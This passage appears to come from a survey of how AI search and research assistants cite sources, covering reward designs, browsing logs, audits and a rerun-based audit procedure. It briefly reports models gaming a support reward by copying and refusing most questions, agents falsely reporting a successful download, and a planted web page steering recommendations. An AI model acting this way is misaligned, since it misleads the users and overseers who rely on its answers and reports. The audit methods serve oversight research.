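Blocking attention is a more direct test than measuring it. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, prevented chosen parts of the input from passing information to others in a run of nine layers. They then measured how much less likely the model became to write the same answer. With *p* as the original probability of the whole answer, *p′* as its probability under the block, and *L* as its length in tokens,

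change = (*p′*^(1/L) − *p*^(1/L)) ÷ *p*^(1/L)

The root keeps long answers comparable with short ones. If a block makes each of 125 tokens 5% less likely, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.8%, but the formula gives a fall of 5%.

The researchers applied this to three open multimodal models. When the models reasoned step by step about charts, visual information contributed throughout, but the final answer drew mainly on the text the model had already written. A method that checks only the direct link between the chart and the final "31%" could therefore miss that the model had read the number off the chart three sentences earlier. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) addresses this by tracing how image and text tokens contribute to the answer, both directly and indirectly.

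### What training can reward

Training on correct answers alone didn't reliably improve citations in the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested. A developer can instead reward support, agreement with annotated evidence, or reliance. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, examine rewards for support. *MCite-RL* rewards agreement with annotated boxes, and Liu, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful in Steps*, reward a search plan for finding annotated sources. Two text-only methods remove sources to obtain their training signal: one by Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, and one by Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*

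| Method | Input | Training rewards | Main test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | text | support | support |
| *MCite-RL* | page screenshots | agreement with annotation | agreement, then support |
| Liu and colleagues | text and images | agreement with annotation | support |
| Chuang and colleagues | text | reliance | support |
| Zhou and colleagues | text | reliance | reliance |

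Only the last method both trains and tests for reliance, and it doesn't handle images.

### Rewarding support can reward copying

A model rewarded for each sentence that its passages support can earn the reward most easily by copying from them. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of supported sentences rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of expected short answers that the model gave fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A penalty for copying led the model to decline to answer 64.5% of the questions.

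Their own method credits only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question and that the passages support. Across 20 combinations of models and question sets, it lowered the median error rate of such sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones.

Copied sentences probably do rely on the passages, since a model will seldom reproduce a long run of words from an obscure page from memory. The first reward may therefore have increased reliance on the passages while making the answers worse. The improved reward favours sentences in the model's own words, whose origin is harder to establish, and it would still credit a sentence written from memory if a passage happened to support it.

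### Rewarding the right box on a page

*MCite-RL* trains Qwen2.5-VL models to search for a page, crop its screenshot in steps, and give an answer with a box around the evidence. The reward combines four scores between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.40 × answer + 0.35 × final box + 0.10 × last crop + 0.15 × retrieval

The reward for the final box is its overlap with the annotated box, so a box that is too large scores lower. The reward for the last crop is the fraction of the annotated box it contains, which discourages the model from cropping out evidence. A model that skips a required step gets no reward.

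Removing parts of the reward for the 7-billion-parameter model changed its results on Wikipedia pages as follows:

| Training | Correct answers | Overlap with annotated box |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary retrieval | 40.8% | 1.6% |
| Full reward | 60.0% | 36.1% |
| No citation rewards | 54.2% | 20.6% |
| No reward for the final box | 54.0% | 13.2% |
| No reward for the answer | 53.2% | 41.7% |

Rewarding citations also improved the answers, perhaps because it taught the model to look in the right place. But the boxes were most accurate when training ignored the answer, so the model can get better at locating evidence without getting better at answering from it. A judge model found that the boxes sufficiently supported 45% of answers on both Wikipedia pages and financial documents, compared with 3% and 6% respectively for ordinary retrieval.

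The developers argue that the answer is grounded in the evidence because the model produces the answer and box together from the last crop. However, the interaction history also includes the full page and earlier crops, so the answer may come from those or from the model's training. Covering the final box and repeating the question would test this, but the published tests check only agreement and support.

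The examples used to teach the procedure are a further reason for doubt. GPT-5 wrote them after receiving the correct answer and the annotated box. It was told to start with a large crop and narrow it down, without letting the early crops come close to the final box. The examples are therefore post-rationalisations written as a search ("I need to zoom in further"), and a model that imitates them may learn to present a search that didn't determine its answer.

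### Rewarding sources the answer needs

Chuang and colleagues reward a citation if the cited sentences are necessary and sufficient for the model to write its statement. Let *C* be all the sentences in the input and *E* the cited ones:

- necessity = log P(statement | *C*) − log P(statement | *C* without *E*)
- sufficiency = log P(statement | *E* alone) − log P(statement | *C*)

When the two are added, the terms for the full input cancel:

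reward = log P(statement | *E* alone) − log P(statement | *C* without *E*)

Redundant sources show what this reward favours. The table reuses the probabilities from the leave-one-out example: 0.95 with a passage and an image, 0.90 with the passage alone, 0.80 with the image alone and 0.30 with neither. The method has so far handled only text, but the arithmetic would be the same:

| Citation | Reward |
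|---|---|
| Passage and image | ln(0.95 ÷ 0.30) = 1.15 |
| Passage only | ln(0.90 ÷ 0.80) = 0.12 |
| Image only | ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.12 |
| None | ln(0.30 ÷ 0.95) = −1.15 |

The model would learn to cite both redundant sources. This avoids the low scores that leave-one-out gives such sources, but it doesn't show which one the model used. If the model can answer without the sources and gives the same answer with probability 0.95 in every condition, all four rewards are zero, so training doesn't encourage it to leave the claim uncited.

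The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned to cite by training on 45,000 annotated examples. For each statement, the model proposed ten alternative citations, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. This selection raised average F1 from 73.8% to 77.5%. Training the model to prefer the selected citations over its original ones gave 77.9%, and doing both gave 79.1%.

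The model tended to produce longer citations because the chosen citations in its training data were slightly longer than the originals. On one set of questions, training without a correction raised the average citation length from 84 to 153 tokens, and precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. The researchers corrected this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations, so that length no longer distinguished good examples from bad ones. With the correction, precision rose to 82.3%.

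Selecting a citation leaves the statement unchanged, and the training hardly affected the accuracy of the answers. The method tries to make citations report which sources the model already relies on, without making the model rely on them more. The F1 scores can't show whether the method succeeded, because they come from GPT-4o's judgments of whether the citations support the statements. Changing or removing the newly cited sentences in held-out questions would be a better test.

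### Training the report itself

Zhou and colleagues ask a model to end its answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON" and names the information it depended on, or "none". To label the line, they remove one piece of information and ask the question four more times. For example, if a user suggests an answer and the model gives it, they remove the suggestion. The suggestion counts as influential if at most one of the four new answers matches it, and as not influential if at least three do. They discard cases where two match.

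They then rewrite only the last line of the model's response to fit the label, and train the model on the edited response. They measure balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model credits influential information and how often it leaves out other information. Random guessing scores 50%.

Without this training, eleven leading models scored 50–66% on user suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it mattered and didn't credit it in 77% of those where it didn't matter, so its score was the average, 66%. Training raised Qwen3-8B from 49% to 86%, and all four open models the researchers trained reached 85–90%. When they instead trained Qwen3-8B to report the influence in its reasoning, it scored 74% in the reasoning but stayed at 50% in the final line. Training on randomly shuffled labels didn't help, so the gain came from the labels' content.

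A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 76–89% on this test, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Cases where the answer and the suggestion agree are a better test, because there the rule does no better than guessing. In these cases, the trained models still distinguished suggestions that had changed their answer from those that hadn't. Most of their remaining errors, in about one response in six, came from mistaking agreement with the suggestion for dependence on it.

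The training covered suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers, and its effects partly carried over to other kinds of information. Training on suggestions alone made reports about other kinds of information worse, so a model trained on text may not accurately report its use of images.

Redundant sources would get misleading labels, because the method removes one source at a time and would count each as not influential. The model would learn to write "none" even if it couldn't answer with all of them removed. This problem didn't arise in the published tests, which used single pieces of information or pieces that disagreed. Removing redundant sources together would allow a correct label for the group.

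### Selecting evidence before writing

A system can also choose its evidence first and then write only from that evidence. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) introduced a text-only version that splits the work into steps, so that writing produces the attributions as a by-product. Its citations were much shorter than those of earlier systems, and people needed almost 50% less time to check facts.

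Liu and colleagues do something similar with text and images. One of their questions asks for the hair colour of the actor who voices the girl mammoth in an *Ice Age* film. A system that gets all the retrieved items at once may cite a photo of the wrong person with the right hair colour. Their system splits the question into smaller ones. It first finds out who the actor is, then puts the name into a second question about hair colour and searches again. It keeps the five most relevant items and writes the answer with citations. The training reward is the share of annotated sources retrieved using the smaller questions.

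With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a judge found that the citations supported 57.5% of answers on one set of mixed questions, up from 38.2% when the model received all the sources. On another set, the share rose from 33.0% to 59.9%. Most of the wrong citations occurred when the model had received the wrong sources. If the system doesn't first split the question, filtering can remove a source that gives only one step of the answer, because that source can look irrelevant. On questions that need several steps, an existing filter improved the citations but made the answers worse.

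This design limits what an answer can depend on. If the writing model receives five items, it can't copy a fact from a sixth, and if it receives only one item for each sentence, the citation can hardly name the wrong source. But the answer can still depend indirectly on a discarded source. The page that names the actor determines which photos the system looks for next, so it affects the answer even if only the photo is kept.

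Selecting evidence first doesn't rule out an answer from memory either. A model that learned the actor's hair colour in training may give it correctly whatever the photo shows, and the system will still cite the photo. Rerunning the final step without the selected items would catch many of these cases, and editing the photo would test the rest.

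## Overseeing a web-browsing assistant through the sources it cites

People who oversee a web-browsing assistant have its finished answer, the citations and whatever record of the session the software kept. They usually can't retrain the assistant or redesign how it cites. To test what an answer relied on, they need to replay the session with altered pages, which only some of them can do.

### What a browsing session leaves behind

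Suppose someone asks an assistant what share of trips in a city people make by bicycle. The assistant runs a search and opens the city's transport page and a newspaper article. It takes a screenshot of a chart on the transport page, writes some reasoning and answers 31%, citing the transport page. Each step can leave a record:

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | What the assistant looked for | Which results it used |
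| List of results | Which pages the search offered | Whether the assistant read them |
| Opened page | That the assistant requested the page | How much of it reached the model, and whether that shaped the answer |
| Screenshot | What the page displayed at that moment | Whether the model read the chart |
| Reasoning | What the model wrote before answering | Influences it didn't mention |
| Citation | Which source the answer credits | Whether the answer relied on it |

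The model may receive only part of a page it opens. OpenAI's search tool has a setting for how much search content the model receives, and caps the total at 128,000 tokens. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), the share of a small research assistant's cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58% when the model received more of each source. The paper calls this share "faithfulness", though it measures only support. An overseer therefore needs the text the model received as well as the page's address.

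The order of events can rule a page out as the origin of a claim. If the reasoning already contains 31% before the assistant finds the transport page, that page can only have confirmed the figure. If the figure appears only afterward, the page may still not be its origin, because the model may have learned the figure in training and not written it down earlier.

Some research assistants divide the work among several models, so the model that writes the report may never see the pages. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) list what the writing model can draw on: a plan, short notes from the models that did the research, and a numbered list of checked web addresses. It may take a fact from a page's title in that list. Each note has its own reference numbering, so the same number can refer to different pages in different notes. Without these intermediate documents,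 an overseer can't tell whether an error arose in the research or in the writing.

The record of what the assistant did should come from the browser software, not from the assistant's own account. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that report a successful download when they have made up the file.

### Logs with pages missing

Even a log from the software may be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied about 14,000 answers given in March and April 2025 by search-enabled models, all of which are now old.

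| Models | Median pages in log | Median pages cited | Answers with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Google's Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |

GPT-4o cited nearly all the pages in its log, but 7% of its citations pointed to pages that weren't in the log. The researchers suspect that OpenAI removed most uncited pages from the log before releasing it. If so, the log is of little help in judging whether the model cited most of what it read.

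Grok, like OpenAI's current search tool, returns a list of every address it consulted. xAI says this list gives "full traceability" of Grok's sources. But the list includes sources that Grok looked at and judged irrelevant, so it can't show which ones the answer relied on.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) had more detailed records. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and analysed those in which the assistant searched the web. ChatGPT received an average of 43 results per question and Claude 17. Grok cited the lowest share of its results, 1.8%, and DeepSeek the highest, 34.1%.

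The researchers also split answers into single claims and had a model check each one against the cited pages and then the uncited results. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support from an uncited result but not from any cited page. Amani and colleagues describe these claims as relying on uncited results, which may often be true, but the check measures only whether a page supports a claim, not whether the assistant used that page.

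### Acting on the right source

Knowing which source an answer relied on helps people fix errors. If the bicycle figure is out of date, the people running the assistant will want to block or correct the page it came from. If they trust the citation, they may fix the transport page while the assistant keeps copying the old figure from the newspaper.

A manipulated page raises the same problem. Someone could plant a false test result on a website to make assistants recommend a product. An assistant might base its recommendation on that result but cite a respectable review that happens to recommend the same product. An overseer who opened the review would find support for the recommendation and no sign of the manipulation.

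The quality of a source matters even when nobody has tampered with it. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports on audits by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard found that Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources only 4% of the time in seven audits between March 2025 and February 2026, but much more often in a later one. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looks for AI-generated text in the pages that AI search engines cite. These audits can examine only cited sources, so they miss any poor source that shaped an answer without being cited.

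Amani and colleagues found that cited pages tend to come from more popular websites than the search results as a whole. This gives some reason to worry, because the assistants may sometimes take a fact from a forum and credit a better-known site that repeats it. They may also be choosing better sources, and the logs are consistent with both explanations.

### Searching to confirm a guess

An overseer may also want to know when an assistant has found the evidence and ignored it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this for text-only research tasks. It recorded each time a search returned a document that supported the correct answer, and counted the document as used if the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The paper reports results for four models, which used such documents 25% to 32% of the time. The true rate could be higher, since a model can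 use a document later or without mentioning it.

More than half of the search queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. The developers conclude that the agents mostly guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation.

Another of their experiments supports this. They gave six models difficult questions, first without any tools and then with a search tool whose collection no longer contained any document that supported the answer. A question counted as solved if any of a model's four attempts was right.

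| Model | No tools | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Average of six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The models did much worse with this search tool than with no tools, apparently because misleading documents drew them away from answers they could have given from memory. In a removal test, therefore, an answer that disappears without the cited page did depend on that page, but the page may only have confirmed an answer the model already had rather than supplied it. Replacing the figure on the page would help to distinguish these cases.

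### When a reader can check the page

For a single fact, it is reasonable to object that the cited page only needs to support the claim, because a reader can open the page and check.

The argument assumes that readers open the page. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Those who do may have a lot to read. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had participants check answers that ranged from direct quotations to free summaries. Participants took up to three times as long to verify the freer answers but found them more useful.

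When a cited page supports a claim, an overseer has enough to accept that claim, but not enough to decide which website to block or to predict whether the assistant will notice when a page changes. Two citations may also look like independent confirmation when the model took the claim from one page and then found another that agreed.

### Audits of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a large audit of AI assistants' answers to news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They did this in June and July 2025, according to the accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit.

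Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI assistant answers they reviewed. The main sample was 2,709 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. DW, one of the broadcasters, reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major factual errors in 20%. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

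The sourcing problems included missing, misattributed and misleading citations, which a journalist can identify by comparing an answer with its sources. None of the ratings required anyone to change a source and ask again, so the 31% figure does not directly measure whether the answers relied on the sources they cited.

### Audits of research assistants

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in various fields. For every answer, the researchers built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One recorded which sources the statement cited, and the other which sources supported it, as judged by a model. Comparing the grids gives citation accuracy, which is another name for citation precision, and

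citation thoroughness = citations to a supporting source ÷ all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it

In their worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of them to supporting sources, so accuracy is 4/7. There are ten supporting pairs in total, so thoroughness is 4/10. These are the results for research modes and GPT-5's ordinary web search in August 2025:

| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
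|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. An average Perplexity report had about six citations, so three or four should have been accurate. Yet it had only about seven relevant statements, and almost none had support from any source. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were for statements that the researchers' model had classed as irrelevant. The paper's text also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than in the table. The judge's decisions correlated with human ones at only 0.62, so the ranking of systems is more informative than the exact percentages.

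*DeepTRACE* also counts the "necessary" sources, the smallest set that supports every supported statement. In the worked example, either sources 1, 2 and 3 or sources 2, 3 and 4 would suffice. Sources 1 and 4 are interchangeable as evidence, so the calculation cannot determine which of them the system used.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on research questions. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the cited links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time.

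The models' citations became less reliable as they searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts when they have too much material.

Their scoring may account for part of the failures. It treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. If longer research produces passages with more sentences per citation, the score will fall even when the model handles its sources just as well.

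Citations that don't support their claims seem to be the more common problem for now. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, 23% to 61% of these models' citations failed the support check. Khan and Bhuyan, who planted words, and Abbas and colleagues, who edited values, found problems in about a fifth of cases at most. They used small models, so the comparison is rough, but it is still a good reason to check support first, which also takes less work.

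### Assistants that read pictures

Most of these audits cover only text. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* includes 40 everyday tasks with pictures such as screenshots, and 100 research tasks with charts, tables and diagrams. Part of its scoring compares the report with a written description of the pictures.

Gemini 3 Pro passed this check on 46% of tasks. Google's research assistant, which runs on the same model, passed on only 36%, although its claims were much more consistent with the pages it cited (it scored 56 out of 100, compared with 38 for Gemini 3 Pro). An assistant can therefore cite web pages more accurately without reading the pictures it receives any better.

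Four text-only models passed the picture check on 14% to 19% of tasks, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, which can process images. The wording of some questions may have revealed what the pictures showed, so passing the check is weak evidence that a report relied on a picture.

This benchmark supplies the pictures with the question, so it doesn't test screenshots that an assistant takes while browsing. According to *ViDR* (2026), benchmarks in this area mainly assess whether systems find, understand and correctly describe visual evidence. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) reports a citation accuracy of 87.5 for a system that writes illustrated reports, but this too is a score for the finished report. Kim and colleagues' study, which uses edited screenshots, comes closer to testing reliance.

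Developers' own tests also don't check whether a model relied on the page it cites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* report measures how often its browsing agent answers factual questions correctly and how often it gives wrong answers, but a correct answer from memory scores the same as one from a web page. Anthropic's tests for missing context, as summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, come closer because they include cases where a model claims to have a tool that it doesn't have, but they don't test whether it used a page that it did receive.

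### An audit procedure

Rerunning saved sessions with changes shows what influences an assistant's citations better than patterns in its logs do. Selvam and Ghosh found that GPT-5.4 cited 85% of the documents that first appeared at the top of its search results and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. When they swapped the positions of two documents in saved sessions, the higher position raised the citation rate by only 8 percentage points, and in a follow-up test it made no difference. Search engines put better pages first, which probably explains much of the original gap.

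An audit that combines support checks with reruns could work as follows:

1. Save exactly what the model received: instructions, search results, page text, screenshots, intermediate notes and their order. Record the model version and settings, and save the answer, its citations and any reasoning.
2. Draw a random sample of cited claims, with separate samples for claims that cite text and claims that cite images.
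3. Have people check whether each cited source supports its claim.
4. Rerun the saved session several times without changes, to see how often the claim returns.
5. Rerun it with the relevant detail changed in the cited source (value substitution), then with an irrelevant detail of the same kind changed. Do the same with any uncited source that contains the claim, and with all the copies together.
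6. Compare the source that the answer follows with the citation from the original session.

Selvam and Ghosh's method is a good model for the reruns. Their software compared each altered session with the original and blocked the run if anything besides the intended change was different. All 452 planned runs passed this check.

It is safer to restart the session from the moment the assistant first received the page and let it write everything after that again. If the assistant wrote "the transport page says 31%" in its reasoning or notes, editing only the page would leave that copy of the figure in place. Restarting this early also captures indirect effects, such as a page that led the assistant to search for something else.

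To alter a screenshot, the auditor can edit the saved web page and capture it again, which avoids the traces an image editor leaves. If the model received both the page's text and the screenshot, the auditor should first edit both together and then each one alone.

Suppose the original session cites the transport page for 31%, and the auditor runs each version ten times. With no changes, the answer is 31% in nine runs. With the page edited to say 34%, it is 34% in eight. With an unrelated number on the page changed, it is 31% in nine again. This is good evidence that the answer relied on the cited page. The audit can then record one of four results:

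| Source supports the claim | Answer follows edits to the source | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | none | keep the citation |
| yes | no | the answer came from another source or memory, or several sources were enough | test the other sources together and separately |
| no | yes | the model misread the source or went beyond it | correct the claim |
| no | no | the citation is wrong in both respects | treat the claim as uncited |

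Only some cases in the second row clearly show that the answer didn't rely on the cited source. If the answer stays the same when the auditor edits the cited page but changes to match edits to the newspaper, the citation probably credits the wrong source. If the answer changes only when the auditor edits both sources, the two are redundant, and the auditor should count the case as unclear.

Testing three versions of 100 claims ten times each takes 3,000 runs, and testing uncited sources adds more. A monitor that reads the reasoning could pick out suspicious claims to test first, and the break-even rule for flags can help decide how many to test. Adding those claims to the random sample would make the audit overestimate the failure rate.

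### Twelve failures in a hundred claims

Suppose the audit finds 12 clear failures of reliance in 100 randomly sampled claims. The estimate is 12%, but another sample would probably give a different number. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true rate, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

interval = [ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

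With *p* = 0.12 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 7% to 20%. The auditor could rule out a failure rate of one in three, but couldn't tell whether it was one in six or one in twelve.

The formula assumes that the claims are independent. Claims from the same answer often share sources and may fail together. If the 100 claims came from 20 answers with five each, and failures within an answer had a correlation of 0.3, the sample would be worth only about 45 independent claims:

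100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 45

The interval then widens to about 5% to 25%. Taking one claim from each of 100 answers avoids this.

Unclear cases add uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. If 18 of the 100 claims were unclear, the share of failures in the sample could be from 12% to 30%, depending on how many of the unclear ones were failures. A report should give both ends of that range.

Comparing the failure rates of image and text citations takes a larger sample. Suppose 12 of 100 claims that cite text fail, as do 20 of 100 that cite images. The difference is 8 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the two rates could be equal. An audit would need about 330 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

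Sampling the two kinds separately also means that the overall rate has to reflect how common each one is. If only a tenth of all citations point to images, the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 20% = 12.8%

Simply averaging the two samples would give 16%.

### Live pages, new searches and random outputs

A rerun on the live web can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the edit. The newspaper may have updated its article, or the search engine may return different pages. The title of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, suggests how quickly answers can change.

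Saved pages remove this variation, but an auditor usually has to supply them through a separate search tool, and the assistant may behave differently with it. In Amani and colleagues' data, Grok cited 1.8% of its search results in conversations with users and 25.5% when the researchers ran a Grok model through its API. The questions and model versions also differed, but the gap is large enough that an auditor should compare the test setup with the actual product before applying the results to it. Results for one product also may not apply to another. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes an earlier audit that found little overlap between the sources of Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini.

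OpenAI's search tool offers two partial solutions. An auditor can restrict it to cached and indexed pages, which keeps out live changes, although the cache itself may change between runs. The tool can also block up to 100 websites, so the auditor can remove the cited site without building a separate tool. But blocking a site may bring other pages into the results, and one of them may contain the same fact.

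If the assistant searches again during a rerun, it may never open the edited page. Such a run can't show how the model would have responded to the edited page. But the auditor shouldn't discard it, because an edit that appears in the search results can affect which pages the assistant opens. The audit should report how often the assistant opened the page in each version, and give results both for all runs and for only the runs in which it opened the page.

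Random outputs remain even when every input is identical. Selvam and Ghosh estimate that they accounted for 45% of the variance in the effects they measured with one run per version. Averaging *k* runs reduces that share to

(0.45 ÷ *k*) ÷ (0.55 + 0.45 ÷ *k*)

It falls to about 14% with five runs and about 8% with ten. The rest comes mostly from differences between questions, so after running each version a few times, an auditor can improve the estimate more by testing more claims than by repeating the same ones.
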